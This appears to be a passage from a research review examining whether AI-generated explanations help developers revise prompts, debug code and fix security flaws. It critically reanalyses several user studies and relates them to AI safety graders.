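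People who saw explanations changed the wording of their rules less. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of two sets of scores and not only their averages, gave p = 0.031. This was the only significant result among four comparisons (two kinds of similarity, each tested for explanations and for sample size). Correcting for four tests would raise p to about 0.12. Each participant also supplied four scores, one per revision, and scores from the same person are likely to be alike. If the test treated them as independent, 0.031 is too low even before the correction.

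The semantic comparison showed no significant difference. People without explanations probably retyped more of their rules, but the study doesn't establish that they changed the rules' meaning more than the others did. The measure also ignores the examples participants added to their prompts, which averaged about 11 per person by the end, so it would miss the change if someone responded to an explanation by adding an example.

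He and colleagues suggest that frequent, substantial revisions lead to better results, because the groups that improved more also made larger edits. This compares whole groups, so it doesn't show that the individuals who rewrote the most gained the most. *Much Ado about Prompting* (2026), a study of how language models classify text messages, concludes that the content of a prompt deserves more attention than its formatting or framing. The length of an edit doesn't show whether the content changed. In the refund example, a developer might fix the tool with a few lines of code, while a superficial patch could add several paragraphs of advice about tone.

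The similarity scores can't distinguish edits that fix a root cause from edits that fix a single tweet, so someone would have to read the edits and sort them. A rule such as "sarcastic praise is negative" could apply to many tweets, whereas a rule that names one politician might fix only the tweet that prompted it.

### Explanations that people wanted anyway

Participants still wanted to see explanations. One recommended including them so that people could understand why GPT-4o's labels differed from their own. Another said the explanations "gave me some insights to modify my rules" and thought they might also make human labeling more accurate. Participants complained mainly about the explanations' length.

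These comments are good evidence that at least one person used an explanation when choosing an edit, but not that the edit was good. Most evidence on AI graders doesn't show that anyone used an explanation this way. Participants rated the tool's help in improving their prompts at 6.4 out of 7 on average, although fewer than half ended with more accurate prompts than they started with. People who hadn't seen explanations rated the tool somewhat higher on several questions, but none of those differences was significant.

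He and colleagues expected explanations to help little with tweets, which are quick to judge without them. In their first pilot session, the participant checked labels on passages from scientific abstracts, agreed with nearly all of them and suggested no changes. The researchers thought the abstracts might have been too specialized to judge, so they switched to tweets. This was only one person, but a developer who audits an agent in an unfamiliar field could have similar trouble judging its work.

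### From tweets to safety audits

In this experiment, GPT-4o read a text and returned a verdict with a reason, as an AI grader does. But it was also the system that participants were trying to improve, so its explanations described its own behavior. In a safety audit, the grader explains its verdict on a different system, which is usually the one the developer repairs. The experiment is therefore closest to the case of a developer adjusting a grader's instructions.

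The task was also highly subjective. Kappa across all participants was only 0.249, and their agreement with the dataset's own labels was even lower, at 0.114. When two people can reasonably disagree about a tweet, moving toward the model's answer isn't clearly a mistake. A developer can check a rationale against the facts when the question is whether a customer received a refund. Other safety judgments, such as whether a reply was manipulative, leave more room for a grader to shift a developer's standards.

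Nearly all the participants were graduate students. Most used language models every day, but only five had used one to label data, and none were working on a system they would have to maintain after the study. GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026.

### Later experiments on revising prompts

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeated the comparison between people who did and did not see explanations. Several newer experiments study how people revise a model's instructions, but most of these experiments change the whole tool at once.

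Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, had 16 people write content moderation instructions for a campus forum and for restaurant reviews. Each participant used the full tool for one site and a simpler tool for the other. With the full tool, participants who marked a response as wrong had to write a reason or choose one of two that a language model suggested. The tool then generated three similar cases so that they could see whether the reason held for those too, and proposed a change to the instructions. With the simpler tool, participants edited the instructions and thought up test cases by themselves.

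The researchers then tested the final instructions on 20 real comments that had not been used in the editing. They scored the results by F1, which is high only when a model flags most of the comments that a participant considers unacceptable and few others. The average F1 was 0.69 with the full tool and 0.56 with the simpler one (p = 0.024). People saved about the same number of versions with each tool, and their instructions contained about the same number of policy statements, which is another reason to doubt that the amount of revision matters most. But nine people included concrete examples with the full tool, and only two did with the simpler one.

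Participants labeled the 20 comments after they had finished editing, so the tool could have influenced their standards, as in He's experiment. Lee and Kahng also ran a simulation that avoids this problem. It used artificial users with fixed rules about what was acceptable, and their reasons were correct by design because they came from those rules. One round of revision with reasons and similar cases raised accuracy on the real comments from 40.3% to 50.2%, while a round without either raised it to only 42.8%. Correct reasons, tested on similar cases, can therefore lead to changes that also work on new cases. However, the simulation removed the reasons and the similar cases together, so it can't separate their effects, and a program made the edits.

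*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) tested a tool that groups a content filter's mistakes and summarizes what each group has in common. Users review the summaries, choose which mistakes matter most and pick from suggested edits. All 16 participants preferred this to a fully automatic program for revising their filters, though the two methods produced filters that performed about equally well. A summary of many failures is arguably more useful to a developer than a rationale for one transcript, but no group used the same tool without the summaries, so their separate effect is unknown.

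The work closest to AI graders is *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), on tools for correcting a language model that scores texts. In a preliminary study, 12 people tried to improve the model's scores by chatting with an assistant that rewrote the scoring prompt. Those who had correct scores to compare against looked for the largest errors, while those with subjective tasks struggled to tell whether they were making progress. One participant asked for a local change and found that the model had rescored everything. In response, Chopra and colleagues built a tool that displays general scoring rules, which users can edit directly and the program enforces. Eight experts who tried it rated their sense of control at 4 out of 5, but the study had no comparison group.

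A student project at the University of Delaware, *Designing AI-Assisted Feedback for Prompt Learning*, proposes an experiment closer to a follow-up. People would revise classification prompts with no feedback, with fixed feedback written by a person, or with feedback that a language model adapts to each attempt. The researchers would measure how much the prompts improve and how much people trust the feedback, to see whether the feedback people trust most also helps them most.

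## Programmers repairing bugs with AI-written explanations

Debugging experiments are a firmer test of whether explanations lead to good fixes than experiments on instructions for sorting tweets. Researchers can score a repaired program by running it, but sorting instructions are harder to score because people disagree about the right labels. The results of two debugging experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, programmers preferred AI-written explanations but didn't reliably repair more bugs with them. In the other, software developers were about twice as accurate at finding the cause of a failure when they had explanations.

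### Rewritten error messages

Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, recruited 103 people online and gave each of them a short Python program with one bug. Random assignment determined which of three error messages each person saw:

- Python's standard message;
- a short rewrite of about 25 words, which named the error and the line and hinted at a fix;
- a longer rewrite of three to five sentences, which also suggested what the programmer had probably meant to do.

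The language model Llama-3.1-8B generated both rewrites. Participants had three attempts, and the editor restored the original code after each failed attempt. A repair counted only if it removed the error and the program then passed hidden tests of its behavior. The researchers divided participants by skill, based on their answers to eight Python questions and their years of experience.

The published percentages and group sizes give these counts of successful repairs:

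| Message | Lower skill | Higher skill | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 of 13 | 15 of 22 | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Short rewrite | 7 of 13 | 18 of 22 | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Longer rewrite | 5 of 12 | 19 of 21 | 24 of 33 (73%) |

Taken together, the rewrites raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 7 points worse to 31 points better. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 240 people per group. The study found no reliable benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

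The other performance measures showed no clear difference between the messages either. Most people either fixed the bug on their first attempt or never fixed it. Those who succeeded took 325 seconds on average with the short rewrite, 416 with the standard message and 424 with the longer rewrite, but times varied widely within each group. However, people rated the short rewrite as easier to understand than the standard message and more helpful for recognizing the underlying error.

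About two-thirds of the rewrites' advantage came from one of the four programs, where Python's standard message was misleading. The program had an unclosed string on line 17, but the message pointed to line 36, while the rewrites identified the right line. Three of nine people fixed this program with the standard message, compared with 11 of 17 with a rewrite. On the other three programs, the success rates were 69% with the standard message and 75% with a rewrite. The numbers are small, so this pattern could be chance, but it would make sense for explanations to help most when the existing message hides the cause.

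### Explanations of failed coding agents

For *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) built a coding agent on GPT-4, collected 32 failed runs and wrote software to explain them. The software assigns each failure to a category, then produces a report with a diagram of the run, a written explanation and recommended changes.

Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs, such as product management and design, each examined three failures. They saw one as a raw trace (the full log of the agent's messages, tool calls and errors), one as a trace with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one as the software's report. The order was random.

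| Measure | Participants | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot explanation | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause accuracy | Technical | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| | Non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Quality of proposed fix (1–5) | Technical | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| | Non-technical | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Minutes to understand | Technical | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| | Non-technical | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

The paper's conclusion reports accuracy of 89% and 42%, but those figures cover only the technical participants. Across all 20 participants, the averages are about 83% and 30%.

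Two experts rated the proposed fixes for correctness and completeness, but nobody applied the fixes and reran the agent. Participants who read the full report could also score well by repeating its recommendations, which the experts noted had directly informed the better proposals.

The accuracy figures are uncertain too. Ten people each diagnosed one failure per condition, so if every answer was either right or wrong, the average would be a multiple of 10%. The reported average was 42%, so Joshi must have given partial credit, but the paper doesn't explain how. If Joshi scored answers against the same categories that the software used, participants could have copied the category from the report. In 18 of the 32 failures, the agent had exceeded its step limit without making progress, which is an easy cause to repeat.

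### Why the two results differ

In Joshi's study, the chatbot's written explanations alone raised technical participants' accuracy by 26 points, compared with 47 for the full report. For non-technical participants, the gains were 34 and 58 points. But participants had asked the chatbot how to fix the failure as well as why it happened, so its answers went beyond explanation.

The rest of the gain could have come from the diagrams, the recommendations, the consistent format or a better explanation, because Joshi changed all of these together. In interviews, 18 of the 20 participants praised the diagrams without being asked about them, but this doesn't show how much the diagrams improved accuracy.

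Participants in the two studies also started with very different information. A coding agent's trace can run to hundreds of lines, while a Python error message is short and usually identifies both the problem and the line, so explanations could help Joshi's participants much more. The program with the misleading Python message fits this account, because it was the only one where Moraru and colleagues gave people a poor starting point.

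Finally, Joshi's participants had to identify a cause and describe a change, while Moraru's had to produce a working program. A programmer can understand an error and still write a bad repair, so the two results are compatible. Neither study isolates the effect of explanations on repairs to AI systems.

A Petri transcript is closer to Joshi's traces than to a Python error, which is a reason to expect rationales to help developers with diagnosis. Joshi's study did not test whether the diagnosis leads to a better repair.

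Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, used a stricter check than either study. They gave 25 programmers nine buggy programs and software that could prove whether a repair met a written specification. Everyone saw the software's error messages, and ten people could also consult GPT-4o mini. Those ten solved fewer problems overall. Inexperienced programmers did better with the chatbot, but experienced ones did worse. Some participants spent a long time trying one wrong suggestion after another.

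The groups were small, and all four people who didn't turn up were in the chatbot group. The chatbot offered code as well as explanations, so the study is only indirect evidence about rationales. Still, it is another case where people already had specific error messages and AI advice didn't clearly help.

### Whether poor explanations are worse than none

None of these experiments deliberately compared good explanations with poor ones. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, varied explanation quality indirectly by controlling the evidence given to the explaining model. They translated 12 real bugs from Java to Python and divided the evidence about each into eight items: the code, the failing test, the error message, the documentation and four extracts of relevant code. They used each item alone, every pair, every set of three and all eight together,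 which gave 93 combinations.

Three models explained every bug from every combination, three times each. The same model then tried to repair the bug, given its explanation, and the researchers ran the failing test. This check is fairly weak because a superficial patch can pass it, as a later section discusses.

Each explanation could earn up to six points, one each for being readable, identifying the problem, tracing how it caused the failure, suggesting a useful next step, citing specific code and being brief. Simple programs checked readability and code citations, and the model scored the rest.

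The evidence made a large difference to some models' scores. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given two items, including the code raised its average score by about 1.2 points and including the failing test raised it by about 1.0, while including the documentation lowered it. According to the abstract, very large contexts tend to produce vague explanations, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast scored higher with all eight items than with any single item.

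The next table shows how often repairs passed the test. For bugs with an explanation, each cell gives three results, for explanations based on one, two and three items of evidence, in that order.

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31% | 30%, 34%, 35% | 43%, 52%, 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 42%, 36%, 34% | 54%, 79%, 89% |
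| Grok-4.1-fast | 42% | 38%, 43%, 38% | 49%, 63%, 71% |

The lowest-scoring explanations did worse than no explanation in six of the nine comparisons, including all three for DeepSeek-V3.2. This supports the paper's statement that poor explanations can do worse than none, but it is weak evidence that the explanations caused the worse results.

Each model made only 36 repair attempts without an explanation. Even the largest gap, 34% against 50%, is just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06), and that calculation treats repeated attempts at the same bug as independent. The harder bugs may also have produced the worst explanations and the most failed repairs. If so, the lowest quarter would contain more attempts at hard bugs, while the attempts without explanations covered all 12 bugs equally. Comparing good and poor explanations of the same bug would remove this problem.

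A fairer comparison includes every explanation, whatever its score. With two items of evidence, explanations raised the success rate from 31% to 47% for gpt-5-mini and from 42% to 45% for Grok-4.1-fast, but did not change DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of 50%.

The quality scores also warrant caution. To check them, 12 people rated 24 of the explanations. On the three criteria about causes and next steps, the AI judges agreed with people 74% to 88% of the time on average. But people passed 78% to 91% of the explanations on those criteria, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them slightly more often. gpt-5-mini's scores also contain an unexplained discrepancy. In this check, it gave its own explanations about 3.5 points on just four of the criteria, but in the main experiment, its explanations from the same eight items averaged only 1.4 points out of six.

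The experiment links the content of an explanation to a repair that researchers ran, although no people did the repairing. It suggests that a team using graders should give them the code and the failing test where possible, as well as the transcript.

### How a request for reasons changes the verdict

Asking a model for an explanation can also change its verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met written requirements. Each requirement came with a correct program and a buggy one. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another asked for an explanation after the answer, and the fullest prompt also asked for corrected code if the answer was no.

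On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict. It rejected 59% when it also had to explain and 73% when it had to explain and offer a fix.

The explanation came after the verdict, so the request in the prompt, rather than the act of writing the explanation, changed the verdict. It may have done so because asking for a fix implies that something needs fixing. The effect wasn't universal. When asked to explain, Mistral-Small-3.1 rejected fewer correct HumanEval programs and accepted more buggy ones.

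Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, after checking the programs' labels. Farrag found that one of the original benchmarks defined its tests but never ran them, so any program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. After removing programs with unreliable labels and adding Java versions of some problems, Farrag had 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones.

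| What the model had to give | Jin and Chen: correct programs rejected | Jin and Chen: buggy programs accepted | Farrag: correct programs rejected | Farrag: buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 41.9% | 11.5% | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| Verdict and explanation | 51.0% | 8.7% | 14.0% | Not given |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 60.7% | 7.9% | 16.0% | 0.8% |

The figures for Jin and Chen are averages across their five models and three benchmarks. The newer models made far fewer mistakes, but the fullest prompt still led them to reject about one and a half times as many correct programs as the verdict-only prompt did. The increase appeared in all six models. In 2,537 pairs of verdicts on correct programs, 158 changed from acceptance to rejection and 22 changed the other way.

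Some of those rejections were right. Farrag searched for inputs that would break the supposedly correct programs and found defects in 79 of them. With corrected labels, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving only a verdict and 5.9% under the fullest prompt. These rates may be slightly low because the search concentrated on programs that the models had rejected.

The written reasons were useful in that search. One round of checks found 39 defective programs, and for 29 of them, a model that rejected the program had already identified the defect. A rejection without a reason would have justified another look but wouldn't have shown what to test. This is one of the few cases here where AI reviewers' reasons correctly identified a fault that people had missed, though the fault was in a benchmark.

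The effect on verdicts may be smaller for the strongest graders. In an additional test, the fullest prompt raised Claude Opus 5.5's rejection rate for correct programs by 1.9 percentage points and Claude Haiku 5.5's by 7.8. Both figures are for code review, and a safety grader might respond differently. Petri's judge always writes justifications for the failures it finds, so any such effect is already in its scores.

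In the missing experiment, the grader should write a rationale for every verdict, and the experimenters should hide the rationales from some of the developers, as He and colleagues did with the tweet labels. If the grader wrote rationales for only one group, the two groups might get different verdicts.

### Finding the defect and fixing it

The models in Farrag's study correctly rejected buggy programs in 3,643 reviews under the fullest prompt. The explanation located the planted defect in 99.5% of these reviews, and the proposed fix passed the program's tests in 93.1%. The pass rate for fixes fell to 85.1% on the problems with the most thorough tests.

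In one review, Claude Haiku 5.5 examined a recursive function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its explanation traced the inputs 35 and 21 through the code and showed that after one step the function kept calling itself with the same two numbers forever. The fix moved the remainder to the other argument position, and the function then returned 7. A developer could check each part of the explanation within a minute or two.

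AI judges rather than people decided whether the explanations located the defects. Farrag tested the judges with 30 explanations rewritten to blame a correct line of the same program, and the judges caught all of them. That makes the 99.5% figure more credible, but the programs were short functions with planted bugs.

Jin and Chen reported much worse explanations. Only 38% to 75% named the right type of bug, though at least 91% described its symptoms correctly. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies scored explanations. In one of Jin and Chen's examples, a loop should stop when a number reaches 0 but stops at 12. The explanation identified the faulty condition and gave the correct one, so a developer could have used it to fix the program. It still counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic, while the benchmark label was "wrong value".

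The suggested fixes were riskier when the program was already correct. Of 406 proposed edits to programs labeled correct, 17.5% failed the tests or didn't run. For programs that still counted as correct after the later checks, 28.9% of the edits did. A developer who applies a suggested fix without testing it could therefore break working code.

Farrag estimates the tradeoff for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. Compared with asking for a verdict alone, the fullest prompt would produce about two more false alarms but also about nine fixes that pass the tests. That is probably worthwhile for a developer who can run the fixes, but not for an automatic process that uses only the verdict. No developers took part, so the study doesn't measure how much time the explanations would save.

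A proposed fix also gives a developer a way to test the model's claim that a program is wrong. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's fix. They overturned the rejection if only the original passed the tests, or if both passed and behaved identically on extra inputs. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from 71% to 23%. In Farrag's replication, it reversed only 62 of 195 such rejections, partly because many of the other fixes changed the program's behavior on unusual inputs, often for the better.

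Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, review 300 programs with permission to run code. Codex ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it ran only its own rewritten version. Those runs could show that the rewrite worked, but testing whether the original had the reported fault requires running the original too.

### When a bad explanation is a useful warning

An explanation can also help people by being obviously bad. The evidence is an older experiment in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023). Their system, AutoSD, has a language model propose a cause for a bug, test it with a debugger and repeat before writing a patch. The record of these steps is the explanation.

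Fourteen students and six professional developers each judged whether six patches were correct. They saw AutoSD's explanations for three of the patches, chosen at random. Of the 12 patches in the study, seven were judged more accurately with the explanation and two less accurately. Judging took about the same time with or without explanations.

At least two of those seven patches were wrong, even though they passed the test that had originally failed. One of them had a poor explanation. AutoSD had tried to inspect a line of code that the test never reached, and instead of looking elsewhere it began to suggest that the test was at fault. Only 16% of readers found this explanation helpful, yet those who saw it judged the patch more accurately than those who didn't. Kang and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the weak reasoning and became rightly suspicious of the patch.

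On another patch, people did worse with the explanation. Those who answered incorrectly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without examining it closely. Only about ten people judged each patch, and roughly half of them saw the explanation, so either result could be chance. The participants were reviewing finished patches, not choosing repairs.

Only one of the six professionals was satisfied with AutoSD, compared with more than half of the students. Some professionals said they would have to verify the explanations rigorously, and that even then the explanations would be of limited value unless they connected the code to what the software was supposed to do.

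The helpful warning depended on readers seeing AutoSD's failed attempts. The cause may be just as uncertain when a grader returns only a finished justification, but the developer then has no failed experiment to notice. With Petri, the closest equivalent would be a rationale citing a message that doesn't support its claim.

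## Security findings and the type of fix reviewers propose

In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people security warnings with AI-written explanations and asked how they would fix the code. The researchers graded the type of repair people proposed, because a repair can pass a test without removing the underlying fault. Among experiments with people, this one comes closest to recording whether someone chose a root-cause fix or a superficial patch.

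The warnings came from static analysis, in which a program checks source code against written rules without running it. For instance, a clinic's website might build a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box. A visitor could then read private records by typing a fragment of query language, an attack known as SQL injection. A static analysis tool can trace the visitor's text from the search box to the database and flag the line that builds the query. The warning might be a false alarm, for example if other code has already made the text safe.

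A fix family is the general mechanism needed to fix a weakness. For SQL injection, the usual mechanism is a prepared statement, which sends the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can't change the query. A developer who only blocks quotation marks in a search box may stop the reported attack but leave the query open to others.

Johnson and colleagues rated each proposal on four levels. The examples here are invented:

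| Rating | Meaning | Example for SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Names the right mechanism | "Use a prepared statement" |
| Partial | Right family, but vague or incomplete | "Sanitize the input" |
| Incorrect | Wrong family, or doesn't address the weakness | "Limit which servers the site can contact" |
| None | Proposes no fix | "This isn't a real problem" |

A correct rating doesn't guarantee a root-cause fix. Participants only described or sketched their fixes, and a developer could use a prepared statement for the reported query while leaving the same flaw in another query.

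### Two versions of one tool

The experiment compared two versions of SAFE, a code editor add-on that uses a language model to explain static analysis warnings. Participants knew the original version as SAFE-Blue and the redesigned one as SAFE-Red.

SAFE-Blue sends the model the warning and the nearby code in a single request for the problem's cause, its consequences and ways to mitigate it. The reader can choose a beginner, intermediate or advanced explanation. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt.

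SAFE-Red requires an agent to look up the rule behind a warning and read the project's code before writing an explanation. The explanation opens with a one-sentence summary, followed by sections on what the problem is, why it matters, where it is and how to fix it. The section on how to fix it describes an attack, a specific fix and why the fix works. Readers can also follow the untrusted data through the code, with a short note on each step.

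Both versions therefore explained the warning and offered advice on fixing it, and nobody in the experiment saw a warning alone.

Ten of the 24 participants were software developers. The others included four students, two researchers, a security engineer and two managers from outside software development. Half had less than a year of experience with Java, the language of the code they reviewed, and 14 had never used a static analysis tool.

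The code came from an unpublished web application that the researchers' institute uses for security training. The researchers chose ten warnings about it, five real and five false, and divided them into two sets. Each participant spent 15 minutes on one set with one version of SAFE, then 15 minutes on the other set with the other version. The researchers randomized the order and which set went with which version. For each warning, participants decided whether it was real and described a fix.

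The paper describes its hypotheses as registered in advance. They cover the accuracy of people's verdicts, the type of fix, the time taken and several ratings, including trust. The paper also identifies a registered fallback test for the type of fix, but it names no registry, so readers can't easily compare the plan with the published analysis.

### Correct fixes for 19% and 41% of findings

Participants got through 124 of a possible 240 warnings, and 64 of those concerned real weaknesses. Their proposals for these 64 were correct 19% of the time with SAFE-Blue and 41% with SAFE-Red, which is at most about 20 correct proposals in total.

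In the main statistical model, the odds of a better rating were 2.6 times as high with SAFE-Red (95% interval 0.93 to 7.09, p = .069). Adjusting for session order and the set of warnings raised the estimate to 2.8 (p = .064). The fallback test compared each person's average rating under the two versions and gave p = .068. It could include only the 15 people who had reached real weaknesses with both versions.

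If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. That is suggestive but short of the usual 5% threshold, and the interval includes both no difference and a very large one. The three analyses use the same proposals, so their agreement adds little certainty. The abstract gives the result without this uncertainty, as "the odds of a correct remediation were 2.6 times higher", although the 2.6 applies to the odds of any higher rating on the four-level scale.

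The findings are also uncertain because participants left about half of the written fix responses blank. The researchers therefore searched the session transcripts for fixes that people had mentioned aloud. Written answers supplied 54% of the SAFE-Blue proposals and 49% of the SAFE-Red ones, so the gaps don't obviously favor either version. But the researchers encouraged participants to think aloud without requiring it, so they may have missed fixes from people who worked silently. They may also have credited people with fixes they wouldn't have chosen, because they had read the tool's suggestions aloud.

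Two people coded the proposals without being told which version each participant had used, although a spoken comment could have revealed it. After revising their coding rules, they gave the same rating to 16 of the 20 proposals that both coded. Random coding errors would tend to hide a real difference between the versions, but errors that favored one version could create a false difference.

Two of the coding rules also affect how to interpret the result. A participant who dismissed a real weakness as a false alarm received a rating of "none", so the measure combines recognizing a problem with knowing how to fix it. Repeating the tool's suggested fix counted as correct, so SAFE-Red may have done better because its recommendations were more accurate or easier to find, even if participants understood the causes no better. The paper doesn't report how often each version recommended the right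 fix or how many proposals repeated the tool's recommendation.

### False alarms, time and trust

| Outcome | SAFE-Blue | SAFE-Red | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, with "unsure" counted as wrong | 46% | 53% | .59 |
| Minutes per finding | 5.1 | 4.7 | .21 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | .011 |

Participants were right about half the time with either version. Half of the ten warnings were false, so someone who called every warning real would have done about as well. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the false warnings separately, so participants could have over-relied more on SAFE-Red without it showing in their overall accuracy.

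That possibility matters because SAFE-Red's agent has to explain the warning and is not allowed to dispute it. In the 2025 paper, the researchers noticed that the original version's explanations implied a real vulnerability even when the warning was false. A safety grader has much the same problem when it writes a rationale for a mistaken score.

Johnson and colleagues consider the accuracy and time results uninformative because most people finished only two or three warnings per session. They also generated the explanations beforehand, so the times don't include the wait for SAFE-Red's agent to search the code.

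Trust rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. In interviews, several participants said the links to the code increased their confidence, but two said such features made the work easier without making the tool's assessment more believable. Twenty of the 24 thought a developer should make the final judgment.

Among the five-point ratings, the rating of whether the tool gave clear next steps improved the most, by 0.67 points (p = .057 after correction for testing five ratings). Johnson and colleagues consider the agreement between this rating and the graded fixes their strongest evidence, but a clearer "how to fix" section could account for both results.

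An earlier study in the same paper came closer to comparing a plain warning with an explained one. Twenty people judged warnings from screenshots of a SAFE prototype and of Qodana, an ordinary static analysis tool. Those who started with the prototype classified 52% correctly with it and 56% with Qodana. Those who started with Qodana classified 30% correctly with the prototype and 24% with Qodana. Neither difference was significant, but 13 of the 20 preferred the prototype.

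### Restructured reports in the SECGen study

In *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, Mamede, Campos and colleagues (2025) asked people to write repairs and then tested those repairs. Their tool, SECGen, uses GPT-4o to turn a warning from the static analysis program CodeQL into a structured report. The report describes the problem, its location, why it matters and how an attacker could exploit it, and suggests a code patch with an explanation.

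The 25 participants were mostly graduate students, and 14 had no security experience. Each repaired three C programs of about 100 lines, using a different kind of report for each. All three programs could try to use memory that was no longer available.

| Report | Identified the fault | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| SECGen | Fully in two programs, partly in one | Correct for two programs, plausible for one |
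| CodeQL | Fully in all three | None |
| AmazonQ | In one program | Generic advice, wrong for all three |

A repair counted as correct if it removed the vulnerability, added no new one and preserved the program's behavior. It counted as plausible if it removed the vulnerability but changed how the program worked. The researchers checked the repairs with tests, manual review and formal verification software, a stricter measure than the ratings of proposed fixes in the SAFE experiment.

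The main claim is that people needed only 67% as much time with SECGen as with ordinary reports. This figure comes from a statistical model of the correct repairs, which estimates 211 seconds with SECGen and 316 with CodeQL.

But those estimates apply to the first program and a person with an experience score of zero. For the second program, the model subtracts 316 seconds, which gives an impossible time of −105 seconds with SECGen. So 67% isn't a reliable estimate of the average saving. The paper also reports a standard error of only 0.4 seconds for the 105-second difference, which is hard to believe with at most 25 repairs per type of report.

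The evidence on correctness is also unclear. Nobody produced a correct repair with AmazonQ, but it had failed to identify the fault in two of the three programs, so its bad advice may not be the reason. The results table links CodeQL's reports to more incorrect repairs, while the text describes the same coefficient as showing more plausible ones. If the table is right, the odds of an incorrect repair rather than a correct one were about five times as high with CodeQL as with SECGen. The coefficient and its standard error (1.64 and 0.84) give a p-value of about .05, so this result is borderline. The paper doesn't give raw counts of correct repairs for each report.

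People answered questions about the vulnerability roughly as well with CodeQL's reports as with SECGen's. If SECGen did help them repair the programs, the reason is more likely its suggested patch than better understanding. Mamede and colleagues attribute the longer repair times with CodeQL to its lack of a suggested fix.

### Explaining a fault and recommending a remedy

Explaining what caused a failure is different from recommending a fix. Developers can follow a recommendation without understanding the cause, and they can still choose a bad fix when they do understand it. The SAFE experiment compared two combinations of explanation and recommendation, and the SECGen study compared a short warning with an explanation plus a recommended patch, so neither study isolates the effect of giving reasons.

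The same problem affects experiments in which language models make the repairs. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, found that detailed explanations improved on CodeQL's raw output in two of three benchmarks, but those explanations also included steps for fixing the code.

An older study showed some students the likely cause of a vulnerability without recommending a fix. In *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (Islam, Bethany and colleagues, 2024), students tried to repair five C functions. One group saw the type of vulnerability and the line where it occurred. Another group also saw the line that a machine-learning tool had identified as the root cause. The second group repaired 85.7% of the functions and the first group 56.7%.

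The comparison has serious weaknesses. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random. They also report two average success rates, 36% in one table and 57% in another, for what they describe as the same first group and task.

Identifying a cause can also come close to recommending a fix. In one of the study's examples, a program reserves too little memory when it receives a very large number. The tool marked an earlier line that checks only whether the number is above zero. A developer looking at that line may well think of adding an upper limit.

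*Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) compares an AI verdict given alone with one given with reasons. Ten students judged whether six code changes were security fixes. An AI model had labeled all six as fixes, but two weren't. Five students saw only the label, while the other five also saw a description of the supposed vulnerability, its cause, how an attacker could exploit it and the likely damage.

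The students with explanations made 23 correct judgments out of 30, and those without made 19. On the four real fixes, the scores were 17 and 14 out of 20. On the two false alarms, they were 6 and 5 out of 10, and the students with explanations took longer. This is the right comparison for testing the effect of explanations, but the sample is tiny, and the students only had to recognize security fixes, not write them.

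The missing experiment on AI graders could separate the effect of explanations from that of recommendations by adding two groups of developers. One would receive the score and a recommended change, and the other would also receive the cause of the failure. If both groups chose equally good fixes, knowing the cause would have added little. The most useful unseen cases for testing the fixes would be failures that the recommended change doesn't prevent, because developers who understand the cause might prevent more of them than developers who only copied the change.

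### When the grader recommends a fix

Recommendations can help developers fix security flaws. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018), 73% of participants who received security advice built into a programming tool fixed their insecure code. Such advice is easier to give in web security because experts already agree on standard fixes for many weaknesses, such as prepared statements for SQL injection, while no equivalent fix exists for a model that deceives or flatters its users.

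A grader's recommendations are also limited by the information it has. In the refund example, a grader without access to the refund tool's code is more likely to recommend giving the agent another instruction than changing the tool.

A recommendation can also make a false alarm more harmful, because it gives the developer a specific but needless change to make. One participant in the SAFE experiment warned that automatically applying a fix for a false alarm could introduce the defect the fix was meant to remove. Farrag's results on edits suggested for programs that were already correct point to a similar risk.

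The explanation and the suggested fix may contradict each other. In *Closing the Gap* (2024), a study of an AI tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, one user received an explanation that warned against the function btoa and a suggested fix that used it. Such inconsistencies were mentioned in 11% of the study's feedback on explanations. A developer who reads only the suggested fix would miss the contradiction.

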